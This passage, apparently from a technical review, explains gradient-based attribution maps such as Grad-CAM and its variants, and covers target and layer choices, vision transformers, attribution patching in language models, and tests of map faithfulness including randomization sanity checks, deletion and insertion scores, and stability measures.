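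In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) search the image directly instead of using activation maps. They divide it into about 64 regions and look for the ones that keep the class's probability high when the rest of the image is hidden. The usual greedy search adds the best single region at each step, so it can miss two regions that help only together. Their method, TRACE, first samples many sets of regions of a fixed size, keeps the best sets, and makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round. The greedy search then starts from the best set.

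For ResNet-101 on correctly classified images, starting the search this way raised the insertion score from 0.8407 to 0.8478 but worsened the deletion score from 0.1301 to 0.1420. The insertion gain was larger for CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, whose score rose from 0.8431 to 0.8679. Insertion scores are high partly because the search directly maximises the network's response to partly visible images. The full search for ResNet-101 took about 3,730 forward passes per image, slightly fewer than the 4,080 for greedy search alone, but far more than Grad-CAM's single forward and backward pass.

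## Choosing the score, the layer and the kind of network

Each of these methods requires choosing which number to differentiate and at which layer to stop. Grad-CAM normally differentiates the class score before the softmax and stops at the last convolutional layer. Other choices can change a map as much as a new weighting rule does. Vision transformers need an extra step because their activations come as a list instead of a grid.

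### The gradient of a probability

Many classifiers end with a softmax, so it is easy to differentiate the probability P_c instead of the score y^c. The logarithm of the probability has a simple derivative:

ln P_c = y^c − ln Σ_j exp(y^j)

Let G_c be the gradient tensor of class c's score. By the chain rule, the last term has the gradient Σ_j P_j · G_j, the average of all the classes' gradients weighted by their probabilities. The gradient of ln P_c is also the gradient of P_c divided by P_c, so

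gradient of P_c = P_c · (G_c − Σ_j P_j · G_j)

The probabilities add up to 1, which allows a second form:

gradient of P_c = P_c · Σ_{j≠c} P_j · (G_c − G_j)

The gradient of class c's probability compares class c with every other class, giving the most weight to the most likely ones, while the gradient of its score, G_c, involves class c alone.

With two classes, the formula reduces to P_dog · P_cat · (G_dog − G_cat). Suppose the dog score is 3 and the cat score is 1, so the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119 and their product is 0.105. Three activations respond to fur, a muzzle and whiskers:

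| Activation | Derivative of the dog score | Derivative of the cat score | Derivative of the dog probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Muzzle | 1 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Whiskers | 1 | 3 | −0.21 |

Fur raises both scores equally, so it doesn't change the probability. More whiskers would raise the dog score but lower the probability of dog. For example, raising the whisker activation by 0.1 gives scores of 3.1 and 1.3, and the probability of dog falls from 0.881 to 0.858.

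Cai proves that the same formula holds for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps before the ReLU, with each class's map in place of its gradient. Some intermediate lines of the proof subtract in the wrong order, but the result is correct. The formula fails for Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, which remove negative derivatives before combining anything.

Cai shows that, for a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, ResNet-18's Grad-CAM map for the "tiger cat" score also highlighted the dog, while the map for the probability did not. The first map may be correct, although Cai treats it as a mistake, because the dog's fur could raise the cat score while raising the boxer score more. In that case, the first map would show what raises the cat score, and the second would show what raises it relative to the scores of other classes.

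*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) gives a stronger argument for using probabilities. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the image. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every image and still have different score gradients. For example, adding 1 to the weights that connect a single channel of a ResNet-50 to all 1,000 classes would change no probability, but it would brighten every class's CAM map wherever that channel is active. Training compares only the probabilities with the labels, so it favours neither network, apart from any penalty on large weights. The gradient of a probability is the same for both networks because the shared amount cancels.

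### Small gradients at high confidence

The usual objection to probabilities is that their gradients vanish when the network is confident. The formula shows how. It can also be written as

gradient of P_c = P_c · (1 − P_c) · (G_c − R)

where R is the average of the rivals' gradients, weighted by each rival's share of the remaining probability. At a probability of 0.999, the factor in front is about 0.001. But it is a single number for the whole map, so dividing the map by its maximum removes it. A confident prediction makes the raw map faint without changing its pattern.

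Rounding limits this remedy. Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, but the map computed from the probability failed to highlight the animal. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds such a probability to exactly 1, so the software computes 1 − P_c as zero. The class's own gradient then becomes zero, while the other classes' tiny gradients can remain. Rescaling can't restore the lost gradient. Programs that add a small constant before dividing by the maximum can also turn a very faint map black.

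The log-probability is a third possible target. Its gradient is the probability's gradient divided by P_c, so for Grad-CAM the two give the same map after rescaling. Lerma and Lucas compared them on a VGG-19 and found barely visible differences, which must come from numerical error. They did see a difference for methods that average gradients along a path, where the choice matters more because P_c changes along the path.

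One can also differentiate the difference between two scores, such as y^dog − y^cat. Its gradient is G_dog − G_cat, with no small factor in front. If there are only two classes, this gives the same rescaled map as the probability. If there are a thousand, the user can choose which two to compare, for example to examine why the network scored "boxer" above "bulldog". The subtraction has to come before the ReLU and the rescaling, because after those steps the two maps are no longer in the same units.

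Cai proposes adding the score and the log-probability. The gradient of this sum is G_c + (1 − P_c) · (G_c − R), which stays large when the network is confident. But it is then almost equal to the plain score gradient, so it barely depends on the rival classes. In the example above, the whiskers get 1 − 0.119 · 2 = 0.76, so they still count as support for "dog".

Sources disagree about which target to use. Lerma and Lucas suggest scores for Grad-CAM, because of the vanishing gradients, and probabilities for integrated gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the opposite, with CAM methods tending to do better with probabilities and path methods with scores. Results for plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two targets, although scores helped these methods locate the relevant region. Neither study settles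 which target is better for a given question, but both make it important to report the choice. Lerma and Lucas found a Grad-CAM program that differentiates the probability, although Selvaraju and colleagues specify the score, so two programs with the same name can produce different maps for one image.

### Earlier and later layers

An earlier layer has a finer grid. In VGG-16, moving from the fifth block to the fourth replaces 14 × 14 cells with 28 × 28, and each cell's receptive field shrinks from 196 to 92 pixels. But the channels also become less specific. A channel in the fifth block may respond to dog faces, while one in the second responds to an edge or a texture that occurs on every object in the picture.

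Grad-CAM works poorly on such channels because it gives each one a single weight. Suppose a channel for vertical edges has an activation of 3 on both a cat and a dog, and the cat score's derivative is 2 at the cat and −1 at the dog. The average derivative is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both animals 1.5. Multiplying each activation by its own derivative gives 6 for the cat and −3 for the dog. An earlier layer therefore suits LayerCAM and HiResCAM better than Grad-CAM, although the derivatives at that layer have passed through more layers and may be noisier.

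Selvaraju and colleagues saw the effect in a 200-layer ResNet. Grad-CAM located both the cat and the dog in a test photograph throughout the last group of blocks, which all have the same grid size. It no longer did so when they moved back past the layer that halves the grid. They saw similar trends in ResNets with 18 and 50 layers, but judged all these results by eye.

Cai's measurements show that using even a slightly earlier layer can affect the results. He applied each method to ResNet-50 at two places, the output of the last block and the last convolution inside it. Both have a 7 × 7 grid, and no convolution lies between them. The table gives the Average Drop (lower is better) on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Cai differentiated his combined target throughout.

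| Method | Output of the last block | Last convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 13.84% | 16.91% |
| HiResCAM | 13.84% | 18.00% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14.27% | 21.52% |
| XGrad-CAM | 13.84% | 40.03% |
| Random channel weights | 67.35% | 67.85% |

The block's output also did better when the highlighted parts were hidden instead of kept. Hiding the parts that Grad-CAM highlighted lowered the network's confidence by 43.82% with the block's output and by 38.37% with the last convolution.

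Three of the methods are identical at the block's output, as expected with a pooled head. XGrad-CAM probably collapses at the convolution because it divides by the sum of the activations, which can be close to zero when some are negative. Negative activations are possible there because they haven't passed through a ReLU. With activations of 3 and −2.9 and derivatives of 1 and 0.5, the channel weight is 1.55/0.1 = 15.5, far above either derivative. This could explain the large gap that Sahar and colleagues reported between Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM. For a ResNet, the output of the last block is the better default.

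### Tokens in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a common version, cuts a 224 × 224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and gives each a token of 768 numbers. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch. The tokens form a 197 × 768 array, and each of the network's 12 blocks outputs another array of that size.

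Inside a block, an operation called attention passes information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for every token in the array. The weights add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted average of numbers computed from those tokens. After the last block, a linear layer turns the class token into 1,000 class scores.

To apply Grad-CAM, one treats the 768 numbers as channels and puts the patch tokens back in their places:

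```
A = tokens at the chosen layer        # 197 × 768
G = gradient of scores[c] w.r.t. A    # 197 × 768
A, G = all rows except the class token  # 196 × 768
A, G = reshape(A), reshape(G)         # 14 × 14 × 768
A, G = channels first                 # 768 × 14 × 14
```

The tokens are in reading order, so the first 14 form the top row of the grid. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a convolutional layer with K = 768.

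Grad-CAM gives a blank map at the output of the last block, even though that is the obvious layer to choose. The class scores depend only on the class token after that point, so all 196 × 768 patch derivatives are exactly zero, and so are the channel weights. Choosing a layer before the last attention operation solves this, because patch tokens at that layer can still pass information to the class token.

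The derivatives of a class score differ before and after an attention block. Suppose each token is a single number, with x0 for the class token and x1 and x2 for two patch tokens. Attention adds 0.8x1 + 0.2x2 to the class token, and the class score is twice the updated class token. The derivatives with respect to the three tokens are 2, 0 and 0 after the block. Before the block, they are 2, 1.6 and 0.4 if the attention weights are held fixed. The full gradient also includes each token's effect on the attention weights.

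In the example, the patch derivatives differ (1.6 and 0.4), so averaging them can put contributions in the wrong place, as in a convolutional network with separate weights for each position. Removing the class token also removes its contribution, 2x0, which may hold information about the image from earlier blocks. A patch token near the end of the network has exchanged information with every other patch many times, so a bright cell doesn't necessarily mean that the pixels in its square mattered.

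Swin, another transformer design, has no class token. It averages the final grid of patches before the linear layer, so the derivatives at that grid aren't zero. It also restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, so its grid shrinks as in a convolutional network. In Cai's tests on the smallest Swin model, Grad-CAM on the activations that enter the average had an Average Drop of 31.89%, against 73.23% for random weights. At the start of the last block, most methods did no better than random weights on his main measures. Cai suspects that attention is too complex for an approximation based on derivatives at one point.

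### The 2026 audit of four networks

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested whether each kind of network needs its own kind of map. They trained four small networks to recognise nine patterns in wafer maps, which are 64 × 64 images that mark the defective chips on a round silicon wafer. They used Grad-CAM for a ResNet-18 with added attention modules, a DenseNet-121 and a Swin Transformer.

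For the vision transformer, they used attention rollout, which needs no gradient. Rollout averages each block's attention weights, mixes them equally with the identity matrix to account for the skip connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices over all 12 blocks. The class token's row of the product gives one value per patch, and the resulting map is the same for every class.

The deletion score is the average probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed in the map's order of importance, so lower is better. The table gives results for one trained network of each kind. RISE, in the last column, averages 4,000 random masks, each weighted by the class's probability when the mask is applied to the image.

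| Network and map | Pixels set to zero | Random order, set to zero | Pixels blurred | RISE, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

With pixels set to zero, rollout did far better than a random order, but Grad-CAM on the two convolutional networks did not. The ranking held in all three training runs and on the images that all four networks classified correctly. Jia and colleagues attribute the ranking to how directly each method uses the operations that lead to the decision. They recommend Grad-CAM for networks that end in a spatial grid, with or without attention, and rollout for networks that classify from a class token.

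The size of the grid may explain much of the gap. The vision transformer had a grid of 16 × 16 patches, while Swin's last grid was 2 × 2. A standard ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 also reduces 64 × 64 pixels to 2 × 2. An enlarged 2 × 2 map always has its brightest pixels towards a corner of the image. Part of that corner lies outside the round wafer, where the pixels are already zero, so removing them changes nothing. Jia and colleagues describe the ResNet's maps as nearly the same blob in the upper left for every wafer. They acknowledge that the direct methods in their comparison were also the ones with fine grids.

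They tried to separate the two by applying Grad-CAM to the vision transformer, and got 0.492, no better than the random order. But they took the gradient at the last encoder layer, and one of their example maps is blank. If they used that layer's output, the patch derivatives were zero by construction, and a blank map can only rank pixels arbitrarily. The control would then not show how well Grad-CAM works at a usable layer. Their estimate that direct reading accounts for about 42% of rollout's advantage depends on this control.

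The ranking also depended on the test. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of zeroing them, the ResNet came first and rollout fell to third. On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products, Grad-CAM on the ResNet scored 0.413 and rollout 0.770, although these networks were pretrained and each was trained only once. RISE did best on the wafers but worse than Grad-CAM on the photographs for all three networks with a spatial grid. The audit is therefore weak evidence for a general ranking of architectures, though it is good evidence that a Grad-CAM map can be useless on a network that classifies well.

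### Other outputs

A gradient map must start from a single number, and Selvaraju and colleagues note that any differentiable output will do. For a network that answers questions about images, they used the score of one of its 1,000 possible answers, and for a captioning network, the words of the caption. The table lists typical choices.

| Task | Number to differentiate |
|---|---|
| Segmentation | Sum of one class's scores over the chosen output pixels |
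| Object detection | One class's score for one chosen box |
| Face matching | Similarity of the two faces' embeddings |
| Matching images to text | Similarity of the image and text embeddings, or a probability computed from several similarities |
| Answering in words | Score or probability of one word of the answer |

An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes and discards most of them. That selection has no useful derivative, so one first picks a box and then differentiates its score. To find out what determined the box's position, one can differentiate a coordinate of the box instead.

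Face matching usually compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by both lengths. The division changes the gradient. For the embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 4), the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, and its derivatives with respect to the second embedding are 0.128 and −0.096. For the dot product alone, they are 1 and 0. Increasing the second entry of (3, 4) lowers the similarity because it turns the embedding further from (1, 0), but it leaves the dot product unchanged, much as a class score does not reflect the scores of competing classes.

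FAME, by Zhang and Günther, computes such a gradient with respect to the pixels. It changes one face in small steps that lower the similarity, while the other face's embedding stays fixed. The map is the absolute total change at each pixel, blurred and rescaled. Zhang and Günther leave out the derivatives of the lengths, so in the example each step would follow (0.2, 0). For image classification, FAME differentiates the class score in the same way.

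To show what makes two faces dissimilar, FAME lowers 1 minus the similarity instead. Its gradient is the similarity gradient with the sign reversed, so the two maps would be identical after one step and differ only because later steps lead to different images. Zhang and Günther doubt that dissimilar regions always make sense, since it is hard to say which parts of two different people's faces should differ most, and they focus on the similarity maps.

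For models that take both images and text, Gu and colleagues explain either a class probability or the probability of the answer's first word-piece. They argue that gradients through the image encoder are unreliable in these models because the answer depends on how the image and the wording of the question interact. On questions about whether an object is in the image, showing the model only the regions selected by their search method, TRACE, corrected 94.44% of the wrong answers examined for one model and 96.00% for another. These corrections show more directly than a bright area on a map that the choice of visible regions can change the answer. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores is also a natural target, because anything that raises both cancels out.

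### Attribution patching in language models

The same product of a gradient and an activation can show which internal parts of a language model matter. Researchers often start with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and choose a number to explain, such as the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". They then repeat the first run with one activation replaced by its value from the second, and record how much the number changes.

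This takes a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all the changes from one backward pass:

estimated change = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here m is the number to explain, a is the activation in the first run and a′ is its value in the second. If a is 4, a′ is 1 and the derivative is 0.5, the estimate is −1.5. When a′ is 0, the formula gives minus the gradient times the activation, which is HiResCAM's product with the sign reversed. The second prompt serves as the baseline, so an activation of 10 in both runs gets an estimate of zero, however large its derivative, because it can't be the reason the answers differ.

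Researchers can use the estimate to narrow down a large number of candidates, then test the remaining ones by real patching. The estimate has the errors of any linear approximation, and attention can make them severe. For example, if a token attends to two others with scores of 8 and 0, the softmax gives the first a weight of 0.9997, and the derivative of this weight with respect to its score is only 0.0003. If patching a component lowers the score from 8 to −8, the estimated change in the weight is −0.005 while the real change is −0.999, so the component would look irrelevant even though it controls where the model takes its information from.

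The estimate can also miss a component whose opposite effects cancel. If m = 2a − 2 · ReLU(a − 1) and a is 3, the two routes have derivatives of 2 and −2, so the estimate is zero. But replacing a with 0 switches off the second route, and m falls from 2 to 0. Averaging the derivative along the path from a to a′, as integrated gradients does, gives the right answer in both examples but requires more backward passes.

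## Tests of whether the maps reflect the model

Researchers can check an estimate from attribution patching by replacing the activation and measuring the effect. They can't check a heat map as directly, because it assigns values to thousands of positions and nobody knows the correct values for a large classifier. Instead, they test for properties a faithful map should have. For example, replacing the network's weights with random numbers should change the map, and hiding the brightest regions should lower the class's probability.

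### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues computed maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and computed the maps again for the same images. A map that stays the same doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it can't help anyone find faults in the trained network.

They mainly randomized the layers in a cascade, starting at the class scores and working back towards the image. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the cascade had 17 steps, each adding one block of layers. Randomizing one layer at a time and keeping the rest gave similar results. They used four measures to compare the maps before and after:

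- The rank correlation replaces each map's values with their ranks. It is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.
- A second rank correlation uses the absolute values, so it ignores signs.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows.
- The last measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

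Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers were random. In one example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps of a child's skeletal X-ray for a network trained to estimate bone age and for one with random weights. This fits the theory of Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation largely copies edges from the image.

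With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks were randomized, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The multiplication by the input explains both results. A black background pixel has the value 0, so its attribution is always 0. A pixel on the object with the value 0.9 gets an attribution of 0.27 if its derivative is 0.3, and −0.18 if the derivative changes to −0.2. The object stands out in both cases, even though its attribution changes sign.

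In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues tested this explanation by computing integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their SSIM was little more than half as high. The problem didn't appear in a language model that classified film reviews. That model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and summing the attributions over the list largely cancels the effect of the multiplication.

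Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the overall verdict suggests. By SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. SSIM may be a poor measure for such smooth maps, since most small windows are nearly flat in both maps being compared. Adebayo and colleagues found that gradient maps had almost zero similarity to random noise on all four measures, but noise isn't smooth, so this doesn't show how high SSIM would be for two unrelated Grad-CAM maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies an edge map by the Grad-CAM map, so its lack of change suggests that either the edges dominate the product or the Grad-CAM map changed little.

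We should expect some similarity early in the cascade. Inception v3 has a pooled head, so randomizing its last layer changes Grad-CAM's channel weights but not the activation maps. If the weights in the two-channel example change from 1 and −0.5 to 0.3 and 0.4, the map changes from [[2, 0], [3.5, 0]] to [[0.6, 1.2], [1.6, 1.1]]. The bottom left is still the brightest position, even though the weights are now random.

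Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the training images. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the real labels, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit. This result is weaker evidence against the method than the test with random weights, because the digits have a blank background. A network that memorizes random labels must also use the digit's pixels, so even a correct map would highlight them.

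Grad-CAM has since passed a shorter version of the weight test on two small classifiers, one for hand signs in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) and one for plant diseases in *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026). In both classifiers, randomizing the head and the last group of layers made the maps almost uniform.

Passing the weight-randomization test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it is correct. For example, multiplying a correct map by random numbers computed from the weights would give a useless map that still passes. Grad-CAM also passes, but it highlighted a strip of the image that a VGG-16 couldn't use because of masking.

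### How far the result depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a trained network and a random one can produce similar maps because of the task, which is not evidence against the method. If an image contains only one object, the trained network should use that object, and the random network may respond to it as well because nothing else is there.

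They express this in the language of causal inference. The task influences both the trained weights and the images used for the test, so it confounds the comparison. Their remedy is to average the difference between the maps over the tasks from which the image could have come:

Λ(x) = Σ_t P(t | x) · (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′))

S is the map, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test in effect uses only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit.

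Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. Both reached an accuracy of 99%.
- They paired a photograph from one group of five classes, such as espresso, with one from another group, such as baboon. Only the first group determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 77%.

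In all three tasks, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained network and a random one. In the two-object tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label. For a photograph of an espresso paired with another object, the random network's maps covered both.

These results disprove the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. They don't make it a good choice for an ordinary ImageNet classifier, where its maps did stay the same. They also don't address the finding by Nie and colleagues and by Rebuffi and colleagues that its maps for different classes of one network are nearly identical, because the shape and digit maps came from two separate networks. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and didn't test Grad-CAM.

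Their revised test is also easier to pass, since a clear difference on one suitable task is normally enough. They acknowledge that it may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods, and suggest comparing methods on specific tasks instead of ruling any out altogether.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* that the test outcome depends more on the network than on the saliency method. They tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad's averaging, on three object detectors. For 15 images, they scored maps from the randomized networks on six visual criteria, such as whether the texture had changed or the map still traced edges. Higher scores mean the maps are more sensitive to the weights.

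| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SmoothGrad's averaging didn't change any of the scores. The table only partly supports the conclusion, because the method made a large difference for Faster R-CNN. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and works like the plain gradient. They also found that SSIM can mislead, because the randomized Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps that kept SSIM high even as the pattern shifted across the image.

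### Agreement with occlusion maps

An occlusion map shows how much the class score changes when each patch of the image is masked in turn. Because it measures real changes in the score, Selvaraju and colleagues used it as the reference for testing faithfulness. They calculated the rank correlation between each method's maps and the occlusion maps, averaged over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007.

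| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion maps |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP, which passes probabilities back through the network | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all the earlier methods. It did come out ahead, but its correlation of 0.254 is weak. Squaring it gives 0.065, so the order of the pixels in one map accounts for only about 6% of the variation in their order in the other. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the two maps rank two randomly chosen pixels in the same order about 59% of the time, compared with about 56% for guided backpropagation and 50% for unrelated maps.

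The low values are only partly due to the maps. Much of a photograph has little effect on the score, so the order of the pixels there is mostly arbitrary, but those pixels count as much as the ones on the object. Grad-CAM's final ReLU also gives many of them the same value, zero. CAM reached only 0.208, although its map divides the score exactly among the grid cells of a pooled network. A map can therefore be exact at the last layer and still agree poorly with occlusion at the pixel level.

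Occlusion is an imperfect reference too. Its result depends on the size and colour of the patch, and if two parts of an object are each enough for a prediction, masking only one changes little. Unless we know how well occlusion maps made with different patch sizes agree with each other, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.254 and 1 a better method could close.

### Deletion and insertion

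The deletion score from the earlier comparisons is the area under a curve. If p(f) is the probability of the class after removing the fraction f of the pixels that the map ranks highest, the score is

D = ∫₀¹ p(f) df

A low deletion score means the map ranked important pixels first. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area under the class-score curve is better. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both measures in their 2018 paper on RISE.

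Suppose an image has four regions and a class probability of 0.9. If removing the regions in the map's order lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the deletion score is 0.25. If a different order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 0.725. The score depends only on the order, so two maps with the values (1, 0.9, 0.8) and (1, 0.1, 0.05) for the same three pixels get the same score, and the test doesn't check whether the sizes of the values are right.

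The main difficulty is that the partly deleted images are unlike anything in the training set. If blacking out a dog's face lowers the class probability, the cause may be the missing face or the unfamiliar black hole. The outline of the hole can also reveal the object, since blacking out exactly the pixels of a hand leaves a hand-shaped silhouette. Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves some of the information in place. In the audit by Jia and colleagues, changing from black to blurred pixels reversed the ranking of the maps. One could retrain the classifier on masked images, but that would test a different network.

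The two 2026 studies of small classifiers show how much the result can depend on the images. They have two authors in common and use similar networks and the same tests on 200 images each. For the sign-language classifier, Ahmed and Syfullah report:

| Order of the pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
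| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

They conclude that the network relies on the highlighted region, which is usually the signing hand. For the plant-disease classifier, the same two methods had deletion scores of 0.356 and 0.340, both worse than the 0.225 for a random order. Their insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925 were only slightly better than the 0.902 for a random order.

Mandal and colleagues attribute the poor deletion scores for leaves to how widely the evidence is spread. A leaf fills most of the frame and can show signs of disease all over, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of texture for the classifier to use. A hand, by contrast, is small enough that removing it takes away nearly everything that matters. They consider insertion more informative for leaves because it tests whether the highlighted region is enough for the prediction.

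Their explanation is plausible, but the random order may also have had an unfair advantage. If deletion and insertion filled missing pixels the same way, a random order would get the same average score on both, because removing a random third of the pixels produces the same kind of image as restoring a random two thirds. The random order scored 0.225 on deletion and 0.902 on insertion for the leaves, and 0.211 and 0.605 for the hands, so the two tests must have used different fillings, probably a solid colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion.

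Deleting random pixels would then have covered the leaf with specks, much like noise, which sharply lowers this classifier's accuracy. In a separate test by Mandal and colleagues, accuracy fell from 99.57% to 67.33% with medium noise and to 20.16% with the strongest. It stayed above 90% at four of the five blur strengths, which may be why even random insertion scored 0.902. A fairer control would remove pixels in the order of another image's Grad-CAM map, so that both deletions leave holes of a similar shape.

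Average Drop measures how much the network's confidence falls, on average, when each image is multiplied by its map. For the same sign-language maps, the drop was 53.71% with Grad-CAM and 97.40% with Grad-CAM++. Ahmed and Syfullah infer that the more compact Grad-CAM++ maps leave out context that the network uses, but Average Drop tends to favour broad maps anyway.

Infidelity, a measure from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, can avoid making large holes in the input. It adds small random changes to the input and calculates the average squared difference between the change in score that the map predicts and the actual change. Because it squares a difference in scores, it depends on the size of the network's scores. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized the last layer of their Inception network, the infidelity of integrated gradients without the multiplication fell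 from 0.0001 to 0.000002. Randomizing further layers raised it to almost 18,000 at one point. They attribute the rise to a less smooth network, but changes in the size of the scores probably contributed. Infidelity is therefore safest for comparing maps of a single network. A map with low infidelity for small changes may also fail to predict what happens when a whole object disappears.

### Tests with a known answer

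If researchers know beforehand which parts of an input matter, they can check the map directly. The most reliable tests use the network's architecture to guarantee which parts matter, as Rao and colleagues did by giving each photograph in a grid its own head.

Building the answer into the data gives a weaker guarantee. In Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs, the second photograph carried no information about the label, but the network could still have responded to it. The network classified only about 77% of the test images correctly, so if a map highlights the irrelevant photograph, the error may be the network's rather than the map's. Their digit tasks are easier to interpret, because a network that is right 99% of the time must mostly be using the correct object.

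*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* applies the same idea to numerical data. One of its tests uses a small network with five input variables, where one strongly affects the output, another affects it less, and the other three have very little effect. Integrated gradients ranked the variables correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.894, the highest possible value when the correct ranking ties three of the five. The result is little evidence about image maps, because five separate variables are far simpler than a photograph, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

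A method that correctly highlights a planted clue may still produce wrong maps for other predictions. Planted clues are usually compact and decisive, while an ordinary prediction may depend on many weak features spread over the image. Known-answer tests are therefore most useful for finding errors. Localization scores treat an object's outline as the correct answer, but the network may have used only part of the object or something outside it.

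### Stability

Reliability measures check that a map stays similar when little has changed. The Explanation Reliability Index, also from *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, is

ERI = 1/(1 + Δ)

where Δ is the average distance between the original map and the maps after small changes. Separate versions of the index cover noise in the input, duplicated features, updates to the model, and gradual changes in the data. On images, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.87 for noise and 0.77 for model updates, compared with 0.94 and 0.89 for integrated gradients. The comparison did not include plain Grad-CAM.

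The index depends on the scale of the maps. If a map with the values (0.6, 0.8) changes to (0.8, 0.6), the distance is 0.28 and the index is 0.78. Dividing both maps by 100 raises the index to 0.997, although the two pixels still swap values. Index values for different methods are comparable only if the maps have a common scale.

A stable map also needn't be correct, since a method that returns the same map for every input gets a perfect stability score of 1. In one experiment, gradient times input scored only 0.21 for stability over time, but a simple model using the features it ranked highest accounted for 87% of the variation in the model's target. The model built on a constant explanation accounted for none of the variation.

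An unstable map can still be faithful to the model. The derivative of the earlier function, x + 0.01 sin(100x), changes sharply with small changes in x, so an accurate map of it must too.

A stability test checks that a map changes little after a small update to the network, and a randomization test checks that it changes a great deal after all the weights are randomized. A map should pass both. An edge detector's output doesn't depend on the network, so it passes every stability test but fails the randomization test.

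A map's stability to noise is weak evidence about whether the network has learned anything. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the largest change in a map under small changes to the image, using integrated gradients without the multiplication by the input. The average over ten images was 0.26 for the trained Inception network and 0.30 after they randomized all its layers.

These measures use ordinary noise and updates, so they don't cover deliberate manipulation. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which nearly imperceptible changes to an image were enough to manipulate its map. Someone can also alter a model so that its predictions stay almost the same while its maps highlight misleading regions.

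## What people can and cannot learn from the maps

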